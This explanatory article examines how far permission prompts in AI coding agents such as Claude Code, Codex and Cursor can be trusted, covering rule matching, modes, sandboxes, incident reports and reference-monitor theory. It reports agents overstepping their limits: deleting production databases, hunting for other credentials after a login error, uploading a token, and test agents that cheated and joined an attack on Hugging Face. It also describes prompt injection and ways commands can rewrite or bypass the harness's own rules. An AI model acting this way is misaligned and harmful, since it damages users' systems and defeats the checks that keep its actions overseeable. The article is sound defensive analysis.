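# Permission prompts in AI coding agents and how far they can be trusted for security

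## How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit code and run commands, so it can complete programming tasks from written requests. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the code editor Cursor. They often run on a developer's own computer, which also holds source code, saved passwords and access keys for company servers. Each can show a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve an action before the agent takes it. Developers use these prompts to catch misunderstandings before they lead to hours of wasted work, and also to keep an attacker or a badly mistaken model away from sensitive data and systems. The second use is harder to justify because the program that shows the prompt runs under the same user account that owns the files it is meant to protect.

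### One tool call from start to finish

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness (also called the agent runtime), does everything else. Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test". The harness sends the model that sentence and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its inputs. Here it names the tool for shell commands, which Claude Code calls Bash, and gives the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. Before anything runs, the harness compares the request with its permission settings. It then runs the command, refuses it or shows the developer a prompt. If the command runs, the harness adds the output to the conversation, so the model has the test results when it writes its next tool call. The cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call. *Codex Source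 Dive (V)*, a post in a series on Codex's source code, describes the same loop in OpenAI's agent.

Anthropic describes six steps in the checking stage to developers who build their own agents on Claude Code's harness. The harness first runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or an employer has written to inspect tool calls. It then checks the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's permission mode and the allow rules, in that order. If the request is still unsettled, it goes to a callback, a function the application can use to ask a person. Hooks, deny rules and the callback can block the call, and the mode, the allow rules and the callback can let it run.

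A developer who writes "never push code" in the agent's instructions changes what the model is likely to request, but not how the harness handles those requests. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, which states that Claude Code enforces the permission rules and the model does not. The instruction is still worth writing as guidance for the model, but it is not a security control.

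Once the harness accepts a call, the operating system treats the command like any other program the user has started, so it can read, change or delete whatever the user can. According to a guide for staff and students at the University of Vermont, the harness evaluates the permission rules "inside the Claude Code process" before the tool runs. The rules can't restrict the command after that. In the mode that relies on manual approval, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the workspace, the project folder in which the user starts the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that this boundary is only a prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

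### Allow, ask and deny

Few people want to answer a prompt for every file the agent opens, so the harness stores permission rules. An allow rule lets matching tool calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and, usually, a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(npm run *)` covers every shell command that begins with `npm run`, since the asterisk stands for any text. A deny rule that names a whole tool also removes it from the list of tools the model receives.

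Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of how specific the rules are. If an organisation denies every command for a cloud service, a developer cannot use a narrower allow rule to permit one harmless command. Claude Code likewise prompts when an ask rule matches, even if a narrower allow rule matches the same call. This order favours caution, but it may surprise people used to systems where the most specific rule wins.

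Anthropic's *Configure permissions* contains a sample rule file, shortened here to three rules. The project allows `npm run *`, which runs the project's scripts, and `git commit *`, which records changes on the developer's own machine. It denies `git push *`, which sends those changes to a shared server. The session is in manual mode, and the model requests four actions.

| Requested action | What applies | Outcome |
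|---|---|---|
| Read the file `src/cart.js` | No rule; reads inside the workspace run by default | Runs |
| `npm run test` | The allow rule for `npm run *` | Runs |
| `npm test` | No rule | Prompts |
| `git commit -m "Fix total" && git push origin main` | An allow rule for the first half, the deny rule for the second | Refused |

The two test commands start the same script, but only one produces a prompt, because the rule matches a command's text, not its effect. Here the developer just has to press one extra key. The last request is a compound command. Claude Code splits such commands at operators such as `&&` and runs the whole command without a prompt only if every part qualifies. If any part is denied, it blocks the whole command.

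Text matching can also be too permissive. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes, but not other ways of running the same program, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A security boundary is a limit that the vendor commits to enforcing, so a way around it counts as a vulnerability. In the example project, a push written in an unfamiliar form would match no rule and would trigger a prompt instead of being blocked. The outcome would then depend on whether the developer read the prompt. Similarly, a rule against reading a secrets file applies to the agent's own file tools and the common commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

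### What "don't ask again" adds

The prompt for `npm test` shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four options: approve, approve and don't ask again for `npm test *`, approve and switch to the mode in which a second model does the reviewing, or refuse. A developer who refuses can add a comment, which Claude Code gives the model as the reason, and the work then continues. Refusing without a comment stops the agent's turn.

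The second answer creates a rule. For shell commands, Claude Code saves the rule to a settings file in the project, and it applies to every later session in that repository. Approvals for file edits last only until the session ends.

A little set notation makes the cumulative effect plain. Let *B* be the set of tool calls that Claude Code runs by default in manual mode: reads within the workspace and a built-in list of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. Let *M*(*r*) be the set of calls that a rule *r* matches, and let *A* be everything the saved allow rules match between them:

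*A* = *M*(*r*₁) ∪ *M*(*r*₂) ∪ … ∪ *M*(*r*ₙ)

With no ask or deny rules, the calls that run without a prompt are simply *B* ∪ *A*. If *K* is the set of calls that ask rules match and *D* the set that deny rules match, both come out of the total:

*R* = (*B* ∪ *A*) ∖ (*K* ∪ *D*)

Now the developer answers a prompt with "don't ask again" and so saves a new rule *r*. The silent set becomes

*R*′ = *R* ∪ (*M*(*r*) ∖ (*K* ∪ *D*))

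which contains all of *R*. It is also strictly larger whenever the prompt appeared because no rule matched, since the call on the screen was outside *R* and is now inside *R*′. Answers to prompts therefore only ever push the set outward. It shrinks when somebody opens the settings and deletes an allow rule or adds an ask or deny rule, and nothing in the ordinary flow of work reminds anyone to do that.

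The formula simplifies a few things. Every part of a compound command must qualify, and in Claude Code, allow rules cannot approve some calls. These include writes to "protected paths", such as the folder that holds its own settings, and deletions of the home directory that Claude Code recognises. These protections matter because the rules are stored in ordinary files, many of them in folders the developer's account can write to.

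How much a new rule adds depends on the size of *M*(*r*), and the developer has looked at only one member of it. `npm test *` is fairly narrow, but the same command can behave differently from one run to the next because it runs whatever script the project's configuration names at that moment, and the agent may have edited that configuration. Rules for interpreters, the programs that execute code in a language such as Python, are much broader. Permission to run any command that starts with `python` is permission to run any Python program, which can do nearly anything the account can do.

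Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. For users with rules this broad, much of what the prompt was supposed to catch no longer triggers it.

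### Modes, and a default that moved

The permission mode sets a baseline, which rules then adjust. Two of Claude Code's modes involve an automatic reviewer, a second model that decides in place of the user whether a tool call may run. Anthropic calls its reviewer the classifier, while OpenAI and Cursor call theirs Auto-review. The table below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and lists the modes roughly from the most questions to the fewest checks. `dontAsk` doesn't fit this order well because it replaces every question with a refusal.

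| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and whatever saved rules allow; everything that would prompt is refused |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands the reviewer approves where it is available; edits normally wait until the user accepts a plan |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands such as copying and moving, inside the workspace |
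| `auto` | Everything, unless a rule or the reviewer intervenes |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything |

Deny rules apply in all six modes. Ask rules do too, but `dontAsk` mode blocks the call instead of prompting the user. Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent still prompts in a few other cases, such as before a recognised attempt to delete the home directory. Anthropic nonetheless recommends that mode only inside a container or virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the host.

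Until August 2026, a new Claude Code session started in manual mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the documentation from late 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Sessions still start in manual mode in organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and in unattended scripted runs. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged another way to grant it.

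In auto mode, Claude Code applies the rules first, then allows reads and most edits inside the workspace, and sends everything else to the reviewer. Switching to auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, including blanket permission for the shell, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package-manager run commands, because Anthropic considers each equivalent to permission to execute arbitrary code. The `npm run *` rule in the worked example is therefore suspended in auto mode, but it stays active in manual mode, where no reviewer checks the commands it allows.

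Descriptions of Claude Code from before August 2026 therefore describe a different default behavior. A study of how people answer its prompts is now relevant mainly to users who have chosen manual mode, to automatic sessions that fall back to asking, and to the argument for changing the default.

### Codex and Cursor

A lecture at UT Austin reduces permission systems to two questions about the agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Codex has a separate setting for each. Its sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and its approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A sandbox limits a program's access to files and the network. Something outside the program, usually the operating system or a virtual machine, enforces those limits. A sandboxed command that tries to access a forbidden file therefore fails, even if its text looked harmless.

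According to Trębacz and colleagues, the Codex default as of 30 April 2026 let commands write only inside the workspace, gave them no network access, and required approval to go beyond those limits. Within this sandbox, Codex edited files and ran commands without asking. Whether a command needs approval therefore depends mainly on where its effects land. Users can still save rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox, which is how the `python` rules at OpenAI undermined the scheme. As an illustration, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval.

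The approval and sandbox settings are independent, so a user can turn off permission prompts and keep the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a combination for automated jobs in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. If the sandbox blocks an action in this setup, the action stays blocked. Codex gets what OpenAI calls full access only when the user also removes the sandbox. Sending approval requests to the automatic reviewer doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

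*Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* records that Codex version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026, dropped the older "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted list. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a newer format that combines file and network limits under one name. If a configuration file still contains the older sandbox settings, they generally take precedence.

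Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to switch it on. Without it, both of the lecture's questions depend on the permission layer, and a developer who turns off the prompts removes most of the protection between the model and the account. A Codex user who turns off prompts still has a sandbox unless they choose the full-access setting, whereas a Claude Code user has the same protection only if they set up the sandbox or a container beforehand.

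Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a mode that checks a call against all three mechanisms in turn. A call on the user's allowlist runs immediately, and a shell command that can work inside the sandbox runs there. Anything else goes to the reviewer, which can allow it, tell the agent to try another approach or prompt the user. An allowlisted command therefore skips both the sandbox and the reviewer. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company deprecated "Ask Every Time", its equivalent of full manual approval, on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. New users can no longer select "Ask Every Time", but they can reproduce it with an empty allowlist. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the workspace, but by default the agent can still read them freely.

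All three companies spent 2026 moving routine approvals from the user to a sandbox, a reviewer or both. Prompts remain in all of their products, whether in manual modes, for actions that would leave the sandbox, or as the fallback when a reviewer rejects an action. Many developers still treat these prompts as protection. Whether they should depends on which threats a prompt stops and how reliably it stops them.

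## Threat analysis and incident reports: what the prompts are meant to stop

A threat model describes what someone could lose and how. For a coding agent, it starts with the computer the agent runs on, because that determines how much a single bad command can reach.

### What a developer stands to lose

A developer's computer often holds GitHub access tokens, cloud credentials and database connection details, as well as source code that may be confidential. Some developers also have the right to publish packages that other people install. The agent's commands can reach all of this. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) gives the example of a cloud credential that the user saved six months ago and forgot. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents and so has an interest in alarming its readers, but the example is ordinary.

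In cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic, the agent works in a virtual machine that holds only a short-lived credential for that session. A proxy outside the machine attaches the user's GitHub credential to outgoing requests. A developer running the agent on a laptop would have to set up something similar.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits that involve files, and 42% of them include harm outside the project folder. That harm is split roughly equally among system files, the user's other files, and secrets such as keys. Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% ended in complete or partial permanent loss.

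The main victims may be people other than the developer. A stolen cloud key exposes the developer's employer and its customers. Stolen publishing rights are worse in one respect, because an attacker can put hostile code into a package and wait for other projects to install the next version.

### What the agent reads and what it can do

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies. Its threat model has three elements: the information that influences the agent, the authority the agent holds, and its autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person checks.

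Strangers wrote much of the information an agent reads. To fix one bug, it may read the project's README, comments in the code, a bug report from an unknown user, a package description and several web pages. All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text, with no enforced separation between the developer's instructions and everything else. A filter can't remove everything that looks like an instruction, because software documentation is full of legitimate ones ("install this first"). An attacker may not need an instruction at all. Jha and colleagues note that a plausible but insecure code example can lead the agent to copy its weakness into the project.

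Vendors filter some of this material. For most web pages, Claude Code has a separate model read the page and passes only its answer to the main model. But Anthropic warns that no system is immune to these attacks.

Bad information can do more damage when an agent has the authority to act on it. An agent that can only suggest code can do little harm until someone accepts the suggestion. One that runs commands can affect the machine and every service the machine can log in to. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, numbered from zero to five. At level three, the agent runs commands and a person approves individual steps. At level four, the person sees only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work. The same product can operate at either level, depending on its settings. A permission prompt is one way to keep an agent at level three.

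Prompts also depend on the person who answers them. Jha and colleagues include in their list of adversaries an insider, or someone using an insider's stolen account, who already has legitimate access. If that person is at the keyboard, the attacker is approving the requests.

### Six causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. In all four, the danger starts with the model's choice of action.

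*Overeager behaviour* means that the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would accept. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking the user. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving.

In *honest mistakes*, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It might mistake a shared database for a disposable test copy, or a colleague's branch (a separate line of work on the same code) for its own. The command may be sensible for what the agent thinks it is acting on.

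*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. Anthropic's example is a file that tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation".

*A misaligned model* would pursue a goal of its own and might, for instance, turn off the logging that could expose it. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model it releases for such behavior.

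An incident in July 2026, after Anthropic published that assessment, is harder to classify. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No attacker directed them, and they were still working on the task OpenAI had set, so this looks closer to extreme overeagerness than to pursuit of a goal of their own. Permission prompts were irrelevant in an automated test on that scale.

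Two more causes lie outside the model. One is *hostile code that the agent runs*, most often in a dependency (a package the project needs). A package can run code during installation or when the project's tests use it. That code makes no tool calls, so the harness checks only the command that started it.

The other is *a tampered release of the agent itself*. An attacker who alters the agent before the user installs it also controls its permission checks. GMO Flatt Security found a flaw, since mitigated, in the workflow that runs Claude Code on GitHub. An attacker could have used it to compromise any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's own. This could plausibly have led to a tampered release, but the finding doesn't show that one ever reached users.

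### Before and after the user trusts a workspace

When a user starts Claude Code or Cursor's command-line agent in a new folder, the agent shows a dialog where the user can confirm that they trust the folder's contents. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), written for the security firm NCC Group, divides attacks by whether they take effect before or after the user confirms.

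Suppose a developer downloads a repository to review a stranger's proposed change. If opening the folder runs the stranger's code before the developer answers the dialog, the vendor treats that as a vulnerability and fixes it. Plaskett describes several such flaws, most of which involved a file planted where the harness would use it too early.

Once the user accepts, the harness loads the project's configuration, which can name programs to start. Vendors regard hostile configuration in an accepted folder as the user's responsibility. They still take responsibility for three kinds of failure:

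- a command escapes the sandbox;
- an action that should need approval runs without it, or the prompt displays something other than what will run;
- the agent overwrites protected files, such as its own settings, without the user's explicit approval.

Plaskett holds the user responsible for the security of the surrounding machine, and the vendor responsible for protecting files outside the workspace and ensuring that its sandbox and network controls work. Plaskett says that before this research, it was hard to tell which attacks vendors would call vulnerabilities and which they would call intended behaviour.

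The line between the two is still disputed. In August 2026, the security company Immersive Labs complained that trust in a folder also covers configuration that arrives later from another branch, including a branch proposed by a stranger. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's reply, which said that this was working as designed because its model "places the security boundary at the trust decision", and that Microsoft's editor VS Code treats trusted folders the same way. Immersive Labs objects that trusting a repository is different from trusting every change anyone later proposes to it, and suggests asking users again whenever executable configuration changes. It concedes that some users would click through the extra prompts.

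Anthropic's position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the user's answer to one dialog. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, researchers at Adversa AI examined the trust dialogs of Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's agent), Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and found that "yes" was preselected in most cases. Plaskett found that, as of May 2026, Cursor's desktop editor turned the dialog off by default and so treated every folder as trusted.

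### What happened in reported incidents

In several of the best-known cases, no permission prompt appeared before the agent did the damage. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent afterwards told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the published accounts describe no harness check that enforced it.

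Explanations of the deletion point to the surrounding setup as well as the model. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt the case offline to test a similar explanation, that development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt case, an ordinary run of the project's tests wiped the production records. Current models wiped the records this way in about half of the sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

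Judging by the rebuilt case, a prompt would have shown a request to run the tests. A developer who did not know about the shared database would have had little reason to refuse. Replit's remedies included automatically separating development and production databases, which removes the hazard whether or not anyone reads a prompt.

Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025. An engineer asked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro had the engineer's level of access and deleted the whole production environment, which caused a thirteen-hour outage in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. Docker, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, says there was no checkpoint before the deletion. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), saying any tool or person could have caused the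 same outage. It then made peer review mandatory for production access. Both accounts are consistent with the view that the agent had too much authority and nobody had to confirm its use.

Attackers can also switch an agent's prompts off. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. According to Docker, the packages searched victims' machines for keys and tokens, and if Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q was installed, they started that agent with its prompts disabled and used it for the search. The security company Wiz identified more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens among the stolen data. Docker also says that in many cases an agent had installed Nx while working. A prompt could have let the user refuse the installation, but the user would have seen the name of a familiar tool.

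In other cases the permission system was on but did not prevent the damage. In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on a Linux system. Docker says he had not disabled the prompts, and that the harness failed to recognise how much the command would affect before it was approved. Docker does not say whether Wolak approved the command at a prompt or a saved rule allowed it.

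A Gemini CLI user wrote deny rules against deleting branches. The tool listed 14 of these rules as active, yet the agent deleted a local branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the failure, which makes this one of the better-supported cases in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of 30 public episodes with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harness should have refused the command outright, so a permission prompt was irrelevant here. The user restored the branch from a copy on a server.

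Only 3 of Yan's 30 episodes were failures of this kind, in which the user understood the control correctly but it did not work. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In another five, the user relied on a written instruction as though the software enforced it. One person told Gemini CLI to leave recent notes alone and show a list before deleting anything, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes. A commenter pointed out that the wording was ambiguous, but a confirmation step enforced by the software would have exposed the misunderstanding before any notes were lost.

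The record is less clear for the incidents Anthropic has logged among its own staff. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager behaviour, but gives no dates and does not say whether anyone saw a prompt. The same post does contain evidence in favour of prompts. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions to test its automatic reviewer, and some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do catch them at least sometimes.

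### Why the reports give no rates

Incident reports show what can happen, but not how often. Nobody publishes the number of sessions in which an agent worked beside the same credentials and nothing went wrong, and many near misses go unrecorded. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had disabled approval prompts while their agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there, but the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation did not count the deletions as security incidents. With a different task, the same setup could have led to an incident like Replit's.

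How incidents are selected also affects which threats look common. Wang and colleagues studied 199 incidents in detail, 67 of which involved coding agents. The table compares the two largest groups in their catalogue, which covers all kinds of agents.

| | Real harm | Attacks that researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| No attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

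Judging by the real cases alone, accidents seem to be nearly the whole problem. Part of the gap between accidents and attacks is probably real, because agents make mistakes every day without an attacker. But a deleted database is obvious, while the victim of a stolen key may never discover the theft or trace it to a malicious sentence in a bug report. Researchers, by contrast, deliberately look for injections. For this reason, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, separates realised harm from demonstrated capability.

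Individual reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

Yan's sample underrepresents cases where a prompt worked. In the 30 episodes, no user noticed the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after the damage. But a developer who reads a prompt, refuses a bad command and carries on has little reason to file a public complaint, so catalogues of failures will nearly always miss such cases.

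### What a prompt could do about each threat

A prompt works best when the harmful action appears on the screen and the user knows enough to recognise it. Wang and colleagues came close to these conditions by adding a confirmation step to some of their rebuilt incidents, with a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for. With that step in place, none of the five models tested caused harm. Real users have less patience and less information, so the result is best read as an upper limit on how well prompts work.

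The table's second column shows the most a prompt could achieve with an attentive user and a harness that works as designed. The third column shows the main obstacle that would remain even then.

| Threat | What a prompt could do | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | Stop it, since the user knows what they asked for | Actions that a saved rule already allows |
| Honest mistake | Stop it if the prompt makes the real target clear | Routine commands with hidden effects, such as tests that use a live database |
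| Prompt injection | Stop the resulting action, though not the injection | Harmful steps that look like part of the task |
| Misaligned model | Stop individual actions that look wrong | Harm spread over steps that each look harmless |
| Hostile project configuration | Let the user decline to trust the folder | Changes that arrive after the user has accepted |
| Hostile dependency | Let the user refuse the installation or the command that runs it | Everything the package does once it is running |
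| Tampered release of the agent | Nothing reliable | Any action, because the attacker controls the prompt |

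## The argument from security theory: why a program cannot vouch for its own checks

A permission prompt can stop a harmful command only if the harness is still the program its vendor wrote and still checks the command before it runs. An integrity guarantee is a reason to believe that the check is the one its author wrote and that nothing it restrains has altered or bypassed it.

The harness can't provide that guarantee for itself. Claude Code has a status command that shows the source of the policy in force. This helps an administrator find a failed installation, but a modified copy of Claude Code could print the same line. The evidence has to come from somewhere that the people and programs being restricted can't alter, such as the operating system kernel or a server that someone else runs.

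### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its advisers worried most about users with legitimate accounts who could write and run programs. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) found that the designers of existing systems had assumed violations would be accidental, so their controls could "contain accidents or errors" but not withstand a deliberate attack.

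Anderson proposed placing a reference monitor between programs and everything they might use. Each time a program tries to open a file, use a device or start another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user's programs may do. The list can be an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, device or program) and the permitted uses in each cell.

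The monitor provides security only under three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it on every access;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size limit makes a complete analysis possible, and without one nobody knows whether the other two conditions hold. For the same reason, Anderson put little weight on "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. If a team fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill.

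### How a harness measures up

Claude Code evaluates its rules on nearly every tool call, but Anderson's monitor checks each access a program makes. One approved test command may open a thousand files and contact several servers, and the harness checks none of those accesses. Even a simple command can bypass a file rule. Anthropic notes that a rule against reading a file doesn't cover a text search of the whole folder, because the search command doesn't name the file.

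Anderson argued that if a system suspends its check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. By that reasoning, a developer who approves `npm test` adds the test runner and every package it loads to the apparatus.

The access matrix also shows whether a command can tamper with the harness. Desktop operating systems decide most file access by user account, so all the programs a developer starts normally share one row. Let *P*(*s*, *o*) be the set of ways in which subject *s* may use object *o*. If the harness *h* and a command *c* both run under the account *u*, then for every file *o*

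*P*(*h*, *o*) = *P*(*c*, *o*) = *P*(*u*, *o*)

When a developer answers "don't ask again", the harness writes a rule to a settings file *f*. So "write" belongs to *P*(*h*, *f*), and therefore to *P*(*c*, *f*). Any command the agent starts can rewrite the rules that restrict the agent, unless something outside the harness, such as a sandbox, gives the command a smaller row.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it writes to its own settings folder. But the harness itself performs this check, which covers only the writes it recognises. The record that a user has trusted a folder is an ordinary entry in a file in the home directory, and Anthropic explains how to edit it by hand.

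Running programs are exposed too. Microsoft's February 2007 post *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* explains that Windows by default gives an account full access to its own processes, so one program can insert code into another. The details differ on other operating systems.

The part of Claude Code that checks commands has to interpret the language of the shell. It splits a command at seven kinds of separator, strips certain wrapper programs, looks inside nested commands and follows symbolic links (files that point to other files). As a precaution, it asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. The check is still growing. Anthropic records that version 2.1.257 began checking the files a command reads through input redirection, and version 2.1.269 began checking the files that the `tee` command writes. Each addition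 closes a gap but gives reviewers more code to verify. No parser could close every gap, because what a script does may depend on a file or web page that it reads only once it is running.

Anderson found a similar dilemma in GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. Likewise, if a coding agent's monitor is the harness alone, it misses most accesses, and if it includes every program that runs after an approval, nobody can verify it.

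### Who could alter or avoid the check

Four parties have a hand in a coding agent, and each can undermine the check in its own way.

The agent's commands run under the developer's account, so they can change the permission rules. They can also change the program that applies those rules if the account can write to its file. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious. A hostile package that runs during the tests has the same access, and an overeager agent might edit a rule because it blocks the task.

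Developers can replace, downgrade or reconfigure a program they own. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* lists ways a developer can escape an employer's rules: run a modified copy of Claude Code, run a version that predates server-managed settings, log in through a different organisation, or connect the program to another company's model service. Anthropic concedes that a modified copy can bypass "any client-side control", meaning any check that runs on the user's own machine. A developer who works alone and does these things is only configuring their own computer. These changes become a security problem when somebody else relies on the rules, or when an attacker is using the developer's account.

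When someone other than the user relies on these checks, it is usually an employer, who writes a policy but depends on the developer's copy of the program to apply it. Claude Code fetches such a policy from Anthropic's servers at startup and checks for changes every hour. On a machine with no saved copy, a session can start before the policy arrives and, by default, continues without it if the download fails. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead. In a later version of the page, Anthropic describes the mechanism as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". A user can bypass it without administrator rights on a device that the employer doesn't manage.

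This arrangement is circular because a saved policy can contain network settings, and a tampered one could redirect the request that fetches the genuine policy. Claude Code therefore does not apply saved proxy, certificate and login settings until the server confirms them. This protects against a tampered file only if the program itself is unmodified.

Everyone has to trust the vendor, who can replace the harness with any update. Anderson described the same problem in the software of 1972. Where the manufacturer maintained the operating system, there was "no way to certify" that nobody had inserted a trap door, a hidden route past the controls. Under the Air Force plan, people with security clearances would write the critical modules in a secure environment.

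Employers today have weaker options. Anthropic provides a minimum-version setting, which stops outdated copies from starting, and a maximum-version setting, which an employer could use to delay a new release until someone has examined it. These goals conflict because a delayed release may contain an urgent fix. Both limits also rely on the vendor's own program to enforce them.

### What code signing proves

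Vendors sign programs to show where the programs came from. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature from the program file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. A valid signature is good evidence of origin. It rules out a copy that someone altered on its way to the user, as long as the vendor kept its key and build system safe and something trustworthy checks the signature.

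A valid signature doesn't show whether a rule was in force at a given moment. An old release keeps its valid signature even if it predates the policy feature. The signature also doesn't cover the rules or startup options, which come from outside the program, so a genuine, current release can start with its prompts turned off or read a settings file that a command edited a minute earlier.

An operating system can go further and refuse to run programs that an administrator hasn't approved. Windows does this with a feature called application control, and Microsoft promises to fix ways around it, except those that need administrator rights or use a permitted application. The second exception matters for coding agents because they are permitted applications designed to run other programs.

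### One rule in four places

Suppose a project folder contains a secrets file with the password to a company database, and the rule is "do not read the secrets file". The developer has administrator rights on the laptop. The table shows what each party could do about this rule, depending on where the rule is placed.

| Where the rule is | Agent and its commands | Developer | Employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
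| The model's instructions | Can avoid it: the model may disregard it, and commands never receive it | Can edit or delete it | Can supply the text but not enforce it | Can change how the model responds to it by releasing a new model |
| The harness | The file tools obey it; a script that opens the file avoids it | Can delete it, or use a modified copy or another tool | Can lock it, but only for an unmodified copy | Can change the check with an update |
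| An operating-system sandbox | Sandboxed commands cannot avoid it; the built-in file tools need a harness rule too | Can turn off the sandbox, or open the file without the agent | Can require the sandbox, but only for an unmodified copy | Can change the limits that the harness requests |
| Nowhere: the secret is never on the machine | Have no file to read, but may misuse whatever access they do have | Cannot read the secret unless the server's owner permits it | Controls access if it runs the server | Can reach the secret only if it runs the server |

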